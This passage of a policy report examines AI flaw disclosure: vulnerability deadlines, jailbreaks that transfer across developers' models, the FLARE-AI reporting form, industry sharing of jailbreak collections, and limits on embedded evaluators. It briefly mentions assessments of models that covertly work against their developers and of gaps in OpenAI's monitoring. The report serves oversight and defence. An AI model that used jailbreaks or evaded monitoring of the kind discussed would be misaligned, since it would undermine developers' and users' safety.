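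It is less clear that repairs have sped up to match. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. That percentage is an unfair measure of success because many reports were recent and 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,862 reports that outside firms had confirmed, only about a third of those would have been fixed.

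A disclosure deadline helps only if maintainers usually meet it. Many are volunteers who can't hire more people when reports pile up. ITPro quoted the security researcher Marcus Hutchins as warning that under Project Zero's shorter deadlines, maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

Anthropic has tried to make the burden on maintainers manageable. It supplies a possible patch where it can, tries to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports, and may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic also gave maintainers another 30 days for serious bugs that had already passed the 90-day deadline. But frequent extensions give maintainers less reason to hurry.

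Project Zero is stricter but slower to change. Its 90-day deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. According to Help Net Security, the vendors that receive most of Project Zero's reports had warned that an immediate cut would reveal unfixed bugs to attackers. They also feared having to fix bugs reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others.

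The two companies disagree about whether a vulnerability's deadline should depend on its severity. Project Zero gives every vulnerability the same deadline, because severity changes how much damage an attack does but not how likely attackers are to find the bug. The worked comparison partly supports this. If each attack did ten times the damage, the total damage under every option would be ten times higher, but the options would rank the same. However, maintainers have limited time, and with Anthropic's two deadlines, they know which bugs to fix first.

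### OpenAI's plan for widely used software

OpenAI, which in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) had left its disclosure timelines open-ended by default, took a different approach in October 2026. It drew up a process for critical vulnerabilities that affect many products at once, based on two months of work on the PHP case. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

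1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the vulnerability and build a fix. They also use advanced models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many users get a head start. For example, a hosting company can test a temporary defence and a security firm can write filters that block attacks.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
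5. After releasing the patch, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Maintainers have the final say over who hears about a vulnerability early. They consider what each organisation can protect, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Everyone gets only the details their job requires, and the group reconsiders the timetable if the vulnerability leaks or attackers start using it.

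The plan suits a difficult repair better than a fixed deadline would. The PHP fix required major changes to the language's engine and came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif discovered the vulnerability. If Calif had reported the vulnerability on the day it found it and followed Anthropic's new 30-day rule, the deadline would have fallen on 10 September. A 14-day extension would have moved it to 24 September, still nearly four weeks before the fix. Anthropic's policy allows further adjustments for exceptionally complex repairs, though, so disclosure under that policy might well have been delayed until the fix too.

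Telling so many people early led to leaks. The PHP release was due on 22 October, but several people revealed the vulnerabilities beforehand, and the PHP Foundation brought the release forward by a day. One of these people, a self-employed consultant, said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* in Tom's Hardware. The security company Chainguard also published its fix more than six hours early.

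MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that the European Union's computer emergency team warned on the day of the release that early exploit code was already circulating. Anyone who had not installed the patch was therefore exposed within hours. PHP 8.1 and older versions will get no official fix, so users who cannot upgrade are in much the same position as if no patch existed.

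Neither company's policy covers flaws in its own models, and the reasons for shorter deadlines only partly apply to such flaws. Attackers can compare old and new versions of downloaded software to see what a patch changed. They can't inspect a hosted model this way, although they can notice when it starts refusing a prompt. Rediscovery may be a bigger worry, since people can use AI models to search for jailbreaks as well as software bugs.

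### Missing measurements for AI models

To apply the worked comparison to a real jailbreak, a finder would need to know how often people already use the jailbreak, how much publication would increase that use, and how much sooner a fix would come. Arora and colleagues, and Bilge and Dumitraş, supplied rough answers for software, but comparable figures for AI models are missing.

The most urgent gap in the evidence is how often different people independently find the same flaw. Google has seen a fifteenfold rise in duplicate bug reports since 2023, which suggests that this is happening more often, but the total number of reports may also have risen sharply, and the figure isn't specific to AI models. AI developers could get a better estimate from their own records. After learning of a new jailbreak, they could search past conversations for earlier uses and publish how many separate users had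 found it, and how long before the report.

A developer could use its usage records to check whether publishing a jailbreak increases attacks. It would count uses of the jailbreak per week before and after the announcement, and compare them with uses of similar jailbreaks that stayed private. The count would need to include reworded versions and exclude uses by researchers and curious users who try the jailbreak because they have just read about it.

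Measuring how publication affects repairs requires a shared list of flaws with dates. Arora and colleagues could compare vendors because outside organisations had recorded when each vulnerability became public and when its patch appeared. CVE records don't provide such a list for jailbreaks, which OpenAI's policy excludes. A list of AI flaws would also need the results of later tests, preferably with prompts the developer hasn't seen, to show whether each fix lasted.

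With such a list, finders and developers could randomly assign moderately serious flaws a 30-day or 60-day deadline, then compare repair times and attacks. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the software data, where the flaws that became public early may have differed from the others. Including a jailbreak that helped people make biological weapons would be irresponsible, so the experiment would provide the least evidence about the most dangerous flaws.

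Someone would also have to find out how users respond to a warning. The audits of face-analysis software measured whether the products improved, not whether customers stopped using them. A developer could count how many customers switched off a feature or changed their settings after an announcement, and a survey could show why.

The effect of publication on misuse is hard to measure for open-weight models because people can run copies privately, where the developer has no record of what they ask. Investigators might trace a few attacks to a particular model, but they would not know how many others had taken place or whether the attackers had learned the method from a published report.

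## Do reports reach every developer whose model is affected?

A deadline puts pressure only on developers who know about a flaw. Some flaws are transferable, meaning they also affect other developers' models. If the finder reports such a flaw to only one company, the others may not learn of it until attackers do.

Suppose a jailbreak works on models from six developers, but the finder reports it to only one. That developer installs a filter within 20 days, and the finder publishes on day 60, when the agreed embargo ends. The other five developers only then start work on a fix. If each also needs 20 days, their users are exposed to a published attack for that long. All six developers could have been ready before publication if the finder had told them all at the start.

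Nobody in this process is responsible for telling the other five developers. The first developer has little reason to help its rivals, and the finder may not be free to warn them. For example, a participant in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty who noticed that a prompt also worked on ChatGPT would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI. Transluce's policy allows such warnings but does not require them.

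Flaws can transfer between models, but it is harder to say how often they do. In a 2025 advisory for CERT/CC, Christopher Cullen described two jailbreaks, each from a different reporter, that affected several companies' AI services. The affected companies changed their services in response. CERT/CC also notified the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which the advisory lists as not affected. A flaw that works on several models may not work on all of them, so a finder who has tested only one or two can't tell which other developers need to know.

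Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that an attack that works on one system will likely work on another, and that whoever finds a flaw would often ideally tell a dozen or more organisations. They give no figure for how often attacks transfer, and they were announcing a tool built for this problem, so the claim deserves some caution.

A flaw in a single model can also affect many products. Dozens of products and services may rely on the same underlying technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. If the developer retrains the model, every product that switches to the new version can benefit. If it only adds a filter to its own app, the other products keep the flaw, and the companies that sell them may not know it exists.

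### What finders run into

Zhu and colleagues announced FLARE-AI, the common reporting form whose definitions of flaw and hazard appeared earlier. Longpre and colleagues presented the study behind it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Researchers had repeatedly asked them where to report flaws that affected several developers. Often the researchers had to report to several places, each with its own form and rules.

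The study compared 12 reporting systems. Four were developers' own forms, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google. One each came from CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE and 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws run by the software maker Mozilla. The other four were the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database, the AIAAIC repository of incidents and controversies, and a reporting framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

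Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and six for incident databases. The rest came from coordination bodies, bounty platforms, safety groups and policy organisations. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Most of the organisations were in North America or Europe, so the study offers less evidence about reporting in China, where several important developers are based.

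Longpre and colleagues group their findings into five problems. The first is that finders don't know where to send their reports. Many AI researchers hadn't heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Those who find a channel often can't tell what will happen to their report. Of the 12 systems, 3 accept anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 share reports or coordinate with other organisations.

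That last figure suggests more sharing than probably takes place. It counts the forms whose operators have a process for sharing and coordinated disclosure, but it doesn't measure whether competitors whose models have the same flaw are told about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

The second problem is that reporting systems differ in scope and vocabulary. Some accept only security vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and a finder may have to read a lot of documentation to learn what each one accepts. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its bounty programme accepts only three. The databases also sort harms into different categories, which makes it hard to combine their records and see that several people have reported the same thing.

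The third problem is that the forms vary widely in how much information they collect. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields and MITRE's has 53. A short form gets more reports, but they may not contain enough information for the developer to act on. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this was critical for deciding what to deal with first. Developers have less time to respond to a flaw that is about to become public.

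The fourth problem, and the most serious for transferable flaws, is that reports tend to stop with whoever receives them first. Even organisations that pass reports on have no common machine-readable format, so a finder who wants to tell several companies has to retype much the same information for each. Zhu and colleagues estimate that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

The fifth problem is that some material is illegal to possess, mainly sexual images of children, whether real or generated. A tester who keeps such an image as evidence, or attaches it to a report, may be committing a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this in its form, although Google sends researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

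### One report for several recipients

FLARE-AI uses a single eight-step form to address these problems. The first step has three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The first two answers determine which questions the finder sees later. Someone reporting a chatbot that flatters its users, for example, doesn't have to describe an attacker's resources.

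In the second step, the finder names the affected system and can leave contact details. The finder then chooses the kinds of harm involved before describing what happened, because people in the consultation thought the categories would help them write the description. The finder rates severity separately for individuals and for society, since sycophancy, for example, may do little harm to one person but a great deal across millions. The finder can also add evidence, instructions for reproducing the flaw and plans for publication. Once the finder has named a product, the form shows links to its developer's policies, so that the finder can explain which rule the model broke.

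In the eighth step, the finder downloads the report and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI preselects likely recipients based on the system and the type of flaw, and the finder can change the selection. The design allows for dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI sends reports by email or directly into the recipient's software, and it can convert them into formats such as the one CERT/CC uses.

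Most of this routing did not yet work when the team released the form as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it, so finders still had to send their reports to anyone else themselves.

If a finder answers yes to the question about sexual images of children, the form blocks the report and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Child-safety experts had suggested that the authorities receive the evidence while FLARE-AI accepts a separate report that names the model but contains no illegal material. Blocking the whole report is legally safer, but it means that neither the model's developer nor other developers whose models share the flaw will learn of it through FLARE-AI.

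For other flaws, the survey's counts give a rough idea of how much work the form saves. The table compares one FLARE-AI report with separate reports to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC, based on the forms as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Report | Required fields | All fields, including optional ones |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (security form) | 4 | 7 |
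| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| Total for four separate reports | 30–31 | 49–68 |
| One FLARE-AI report | 6 | 17–30 |

A jailbreak might belong on OpenAI's other form, for harmful content, which has 6 to 9 required fields. Using it would raise the total to between 32 and 36.

A FLARE-AI report with only six fields filled in would give CERT/CC less than half of what its own form requires, and its staff might have to write back for the rest. Comparing complete reports, for which the finder would fill in up to 30 fields instead of as many as 68, is therefore fairer than comparing six fields with 30. Even that comparison probably overstates how much FLARE-AI reduces the finder's work, because the hard part is writing the description and gathering the evidence, and a finder can paste those from one form into the next. FLARE-AI may help more by suggesting recipients the finder would not have thought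 of.

FLARE-AI can't make recipients act on a report, though. A report that reaches Google through FLARE-AI must still fall within Google's scope, and a developer that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty has no more reason to pay for one because the report is in a standard format.

### Databases, coordinators and the Frontier Model Forum

FLARE-AI relies on the finder to choose who receives a report and on the recipients to act on it. Findings can also reach other developers through public databases, coordination centres and private exchanges between companies. These channels differ mainly in who can see a report.

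Anyone can read a public incident database, including the smallest developers and researchers looking for patterns across companies. The AI Incident Database collects incidents that have appeared in the news, while the AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions from users. But attackers can read the entries too, and nobody is responsible for making sure that affected developers read them. A database that relies on news coverage also misses flaws that haven't yet caused an incident. Public databases suit flaws such as sycophancy, where secrecy protects nobody, much better than they suit working jailbreaks.

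MITRE runs a less public initiative, launched in October 2024, through which businesses can securely share AI security incidents (IT Brew, *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024). It aimed to gather real-world data on how attackers target AI systems. Longpre and colleagues list no route from MITRE's form to public disclosure, so ordinary users would learn little from it.

A coordination centre can tell the affected companies before it tells the public. CERT/CC receives reports from FLARE-AI through VINCE, its online platform for handling vulnerabilities. Its experts and an AI security team review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the developers, sellers and other companies whose products are affected. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, told Carnegie Mellon University that a person who finds a problem in one system isn't "looking across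 all the vendors" for the same weakness. The centre's staff can do that search. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a government coordinator that would play a similar role for dangerous capabilities.

During the embargo, only the finder, the centre and the companies it contacts see the report. The public reads about it afterwards in a published note. The centre is most likely to leave out those it can't identify, such as a small company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model. CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, so the centre may not take a report about a model that encourages delusions. McIlvenny says her organisation can give flaws CVE numbers to make sure everyone affected knows about them, but many AI flaws don't qualify.

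The most private of these routes is through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI companies. In March 2025, its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information with each other. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these as flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

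The agreement lets members use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, a company could test its own model with a jailbreak shared by a rival or train the model to resist it, but could not use the information to build a better product. Its terms also protect trade secrets and are meant to keep the companies within competition law. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

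This is the only one of the three routes designed mainly to pass jailbreaks from one big developer to another. Members can be franker than they would be in public, and their safety staff can exchange working examples. But independent researchers don't take part. Their reports reach the other members only if the company that received them chooses to share them, and the researchers may never know whether it did. The public sees occasional summaries. Governments and other developers are also outside the arrangement so far, although the Forum wants to explore sharing with governments and try sharing with other companies.

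The Forum also concentrates on the most serious risks particular to advanced AI, which leaves out many flaws. For example, members would probably not use it to discuss how their chatbots treat people in a mental-health crisis, even though Transluce found similar weaknesses in several companies' models.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another industry body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarises a report by The Information. The guidelines could require developers to warn each other about transferable flaws, but the summary doesn't mention such a rule.

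### Leaks

Anything that collects unfixed flaws in one place gives attackers a reason to break in. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and respond that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. Finders can create and download a report without sending it anywhere, and they decide who gets a copy. The planned connections to recipients' software would also send databases only the public parts of a report, while developers would get the full technical details.

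This deals with the risk of one large theft but not with the risk of a leak, which grows with every recipient. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance that at least one of 12 recipients leaks it is about 11%. The early disclosures of the PHP vulnerabilities show that leaks can happen even when maintainers choose recipients carefully.

For a transferable flaw, an 11% chance of a leak may still be better than leaving 11 developers uninformed until publication. The choice is harder when the finder isn't sure the flaw transfers, because some copies of the report would go to companies that can't use them. The finder could first send a warning that describes the flaw in general terms, then give the working example only to companies that ask for it and can say how they will protect it. CERT/CC could do this for the finder.

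The objection applies more strongly to the other private routes. VINCE holds reports from many finders, and the Forum's members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks. An attacker who stole either set would get methods that work on several companies' models, perhaps including some that nobody has blocked. That is a reason to protect them well and to delete methods that defenders no longer need, but without sharing, each company would have only its own reports to defend itself with.

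### Poor reports

In the consultation behind FLARE-AI, finders wanted short forms and warned that too many required fields would put people off. Developers and coordinators wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and decide how serious it was. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires few fields and asks for more detail only where it is relevant.

A mistaken report wastes more time when it goes to many developers. If each one takes 20 minutes to read and dismiss it, a report sent to 12 developers wastes four hours in total. Security researchers also warned that a system like this could fill up with reports that differ only in the wording of a prompt, and suggested using software to recognise reports with the same meaning.

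Longer forms probably wouldn't prevent this. Google requires more fields than FLARE-AI does, but its duplicate reports have still increased, and people can use language models to fill in long forms. Asking finders to show that the flaw is real and repeatable would be a better test. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), the proposal that led to FLARE-AI, recommends that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. A developer would learn much more from "37 of 100 attempts on this version" than from a single transcript, and comparable counts from two models would help show whether the flaw transfers.

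The Frontier Model Forum sees the same danger in its own work. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its director urged Congress to help channels concentrate on "signal rather than volume", meaning information that somebody can act on. Channels can do this by limiting who may contribute, but that excludes outsiders who find something the members missed. A coordinator that reads each report once and forwards the good ones lets outsiders contribute and saves the other 11 developers the work of screening. This adds a delay, which could become serious if the coordinator has too few staff.

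### Developers outside the group

Critics are largely right that private sharing leaves out smaller and foreign developers. Of the eight developers in Transluce's mental-health evaluation, four (SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) were not among the Forum's six members in June 2026. If a jailbreak worked on models from all eight, those four would get no warning under the Forum's agreement. The Forum's planned trial with outsiders would start with other frontier developers, so a small firm that adapts someone else's model would still have to wait.

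The agreement includes Meta and OpenAI, which have both released open-weight models, but it leaves out many of the other companies that make such models, as well as the people who download and run them.

The members keep the group small partly because a working jailbreak is dangerous if it reaches people who would misuse it. The Forum also argues that companies share less when they fear legal or commercial consequences. Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what competition law and export controls allow them to share. He also warned that foreign rivals could catch up through large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can copy the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

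If rivals do build models this way, keeping the group small would exclude the companies whose models have the weakest safeguards, because members have the least reason to trust them. Those companies' users would be the last to benefit from a warning. A neutral coordinator can get around some of this distrust. In March 2025, CERT/CC notified DeepSeek, which is outside the Forum, about the jailbreaks that Cullen described, although DeepSeek turned out to be unaffected.

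FLARE-AI should reach small developers more easily, because they need only an email address to receive reports. But Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies with engineers to connect their systems to it could benefit more than those without. For an open-weight model, the finder would also want to send the report to hosting companies, which can warn users or stop offering a version, but nobody has contact details for everyone who has already downloaded the model.

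### Whether wider sharing leads to faster fixes

The case for all these routes depends on developers fixing flaws sooner when more of them know. That is plausible, since a company can't fix a flaw it hasn't heard of, but the FLARE-AI study doesn't test it. The study's trials with security researchers showed where the form was confusing. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effects on the number of reports, the speed of sorting them and the quality of coordination to future research.

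The Frontier Model Forum says its exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gives no number of fixes, no dates and no comparison with companies outside the exchange, so outsiders can't tell whether members would have made the same improvements anyway. Cullen's advisory does record that named jailbreaks led companies to change their services, but it has no comparison group either. Arora and colleagues measured faster software patching after publication, so their finding is not evidence about private warnings to several companies at once.

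Once FLARE-AI's routing works, researchers could compare how long different developers take to fix the same flaw, depending on when each heard about it. Looking at a single flaw would reduce the problem of comparing an easy repair at one company with a hard one at another. Researchers would still have to allow for large companies having more engineers and being more likely to hear first. To protect reports from theft, FLARE-AI keeps no central record of them, so developers and coordinators would have to log the day each report arrived and the day a fix went in, then agree to release the dates.

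## Can evaluators report freely when developers control their access?

Developers own the logs that would show how quickly they fix shared flaws. They also own most of the evidence about how they train, monitor and use their models, and a third-party evaluator can see it only with the developer's permission. The developer can attach conditions to that permission, such as Relman's confidentiality agreement. It can also choose which questions the evaluator investigates, remove material from the report and decide whether to invite the evaluator back.

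Evaluators can avoid these conditions by testing only public models, but then they miss what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught them. A company's staff may use a model long before the public can, and the danger depends partly on the company's own controls. Questioning a public chatbot cannot show whether the company monitors every agent its staff run. Apollo wants to do this kind of work inside companies, so it would benefit if its argument were accepted, but the point about monitoring is hard to dispute.

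### Levels of access

Access can range from using a chat window to working inside the company. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues (2026) propose three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At the first, evaluators send prompts, read the answers and learn little else about the model. At the second, they can see some of the model's workings and get substantial information about it. At the third, they get full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information about it. Charnock and colleagues also consider how much time evaluators have, since full access is of little use without enough time to use it.

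In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. The first level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the fourth uses continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. At the levels in between, auditors get progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

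Deeper access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has proposed a matrix that matches types of access to their security risks. An evaluator's stolen password to a chat interface works only until the company cancels the account, while a thief with a copy of the model's parameters can keep using the model indefinitely. Companies can reduce the risk by having evaluators work on company laptops in company offices, though evaluators may then worry that the company can see their notes.

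A recent estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving shows what deeper access can add. Anthropic had reported in the technical document for Haiku 5.5 that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR put the factor at 1.9 because it could include data on models Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible and the unreleased models made only a modest difference. Without access to that data, nobody outside Anthropic could have known how large the difference was.

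### AEF-1 and the evaluators' letter

Evaluators have tried to agree among themselves which conditions to accept. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, has a standard called *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1). Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025. Evaluators complete the standard's checklist for each evaluation, so readers can compare work done under different contracts.

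Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as shares in the developer, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Early adopters included Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

The question became more urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its systems or staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Six days later the forum published an open letter on how to make such arrangements credible. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart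 Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
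3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
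5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. Companies may make exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Several signatories run organisations that could be hired as evaluators and would gain from these terms, though that does not make the terms unreasonable. The third condition may even be too generous to developers, because nearly everything about how a company trains its models is intellectual property. The condition covers only "critical" interests, but someone still has to decide which interests are critical in each case.

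The signatories also want embedded evaluation to add to public transparency and wider access for independent researchers, not replace them. Otherwise a company could admit one favoured evaluator and use that as a reason to refuse everyone else.

### Who approves the report

Until recently, developers often had the final say over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. One excerpt requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research from their work. It also treats the outputs of unreleased models, and anything testers create using those models, as confidential. Another excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential, so testers bound by it could not freely explain the conditions to readers.

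OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and pointed to published reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular. It also said that it offers to pay all its assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. The published reports show that OpenAI approved some publications, but readers can't tell what it changed or refused. OpenAI's accuracy checks may catch real mistakes, but a tester who disagreed with OpenAI about a fact would still have needed its permission to publish.

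METR got better terms in early 2026 for a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the four could veto the public report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the study without the public finding out.

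Silent withdrawal can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join a study, five of them have a serious problem, and four of those five withdraw. The report would then cover six companies, only one of which has the problem, so readers would see a rate of about 17% instead of the true 50%. There is no evidence that any company withdrew from METR's study, but because companies could withdraw silently, readers would not know if one had.

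A later project at OpenAI had stricter terms on redactions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reviewed part of OpenAI's internal systems from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Keeping the full report private may have been sensible, as it is for many security findings, but letting the evaluators say whether OpenAI had redacted anything would have revealed no technical detail.

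### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its embedded assessments. Three were familiar evaluators, and the fourth was Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to September's White House accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls".

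That pledge is weaker than Altman's, because a company can arrange an independent assessment of its safety controls without giving the assessors anything like an employee's access. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought OpenAI was plausibly meeting the accord while retreating from Altman's promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | What the public gets |
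|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a possible second assessment of its monitoring | A short pilot | Findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
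| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | A short pilot | Some lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI selected a reinforcement learning run for METR to examine. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and examine saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. But OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, according to Mowshowitz.

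A narrow scope can mislead the public even if the company redacts nothing. Evaluators may honestly report finding little wrong with one training run while a different run produces the dangerous behaviour. Readers therefore need to know what the evaluators asked to examine as well as what they examined. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that METR had wanted a broader scope.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use of models. OpenAI can limit the team to agreed claims, models and periods, and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. But it has agreed not to withhold data merely for being potentially unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

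Under the same rule, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from finished reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. This is much better than a contract with secret terms. The rule may still be hard to enforce, because unfavourable evidence about an unreleased model will usually be confidential too, so OpenAI can truthfully give confidentiality as its reason for asking to remove it.

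Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Employees who think managers are ignoring a danger are probably the ones Apollo most needs to hear from and the least likely to speak on these terms.

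Apollo also has difficulty publishing what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If the logs are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it may also keep a true account from ever reaching the public.

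OpenAI comes closest to meeting the second of the letter's five conditions, since it chose four organisations with different skills. It is furthest from meeting the fifth. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the radio report that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed able to speak meaningfully with employees. Mowshowitz adds that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Evaluators may need access to internal messages most when checking this, because employees don't write those messages for evaluators.

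OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not already on the list, and can get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but it hardly justifies leaving out Slack, since Altman had promised access like an employee's and OpenAI knows what its employees can see.

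Two of the assessors have said the access falls short. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, although it also called the pilot an ambitious first step. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Both could evidently criticise their terms in public while the programme was under way. It will be clearer once their reports appear whether they can publish equally unwelcome findings about OpenAI's models.

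### METR's work at Anthropic

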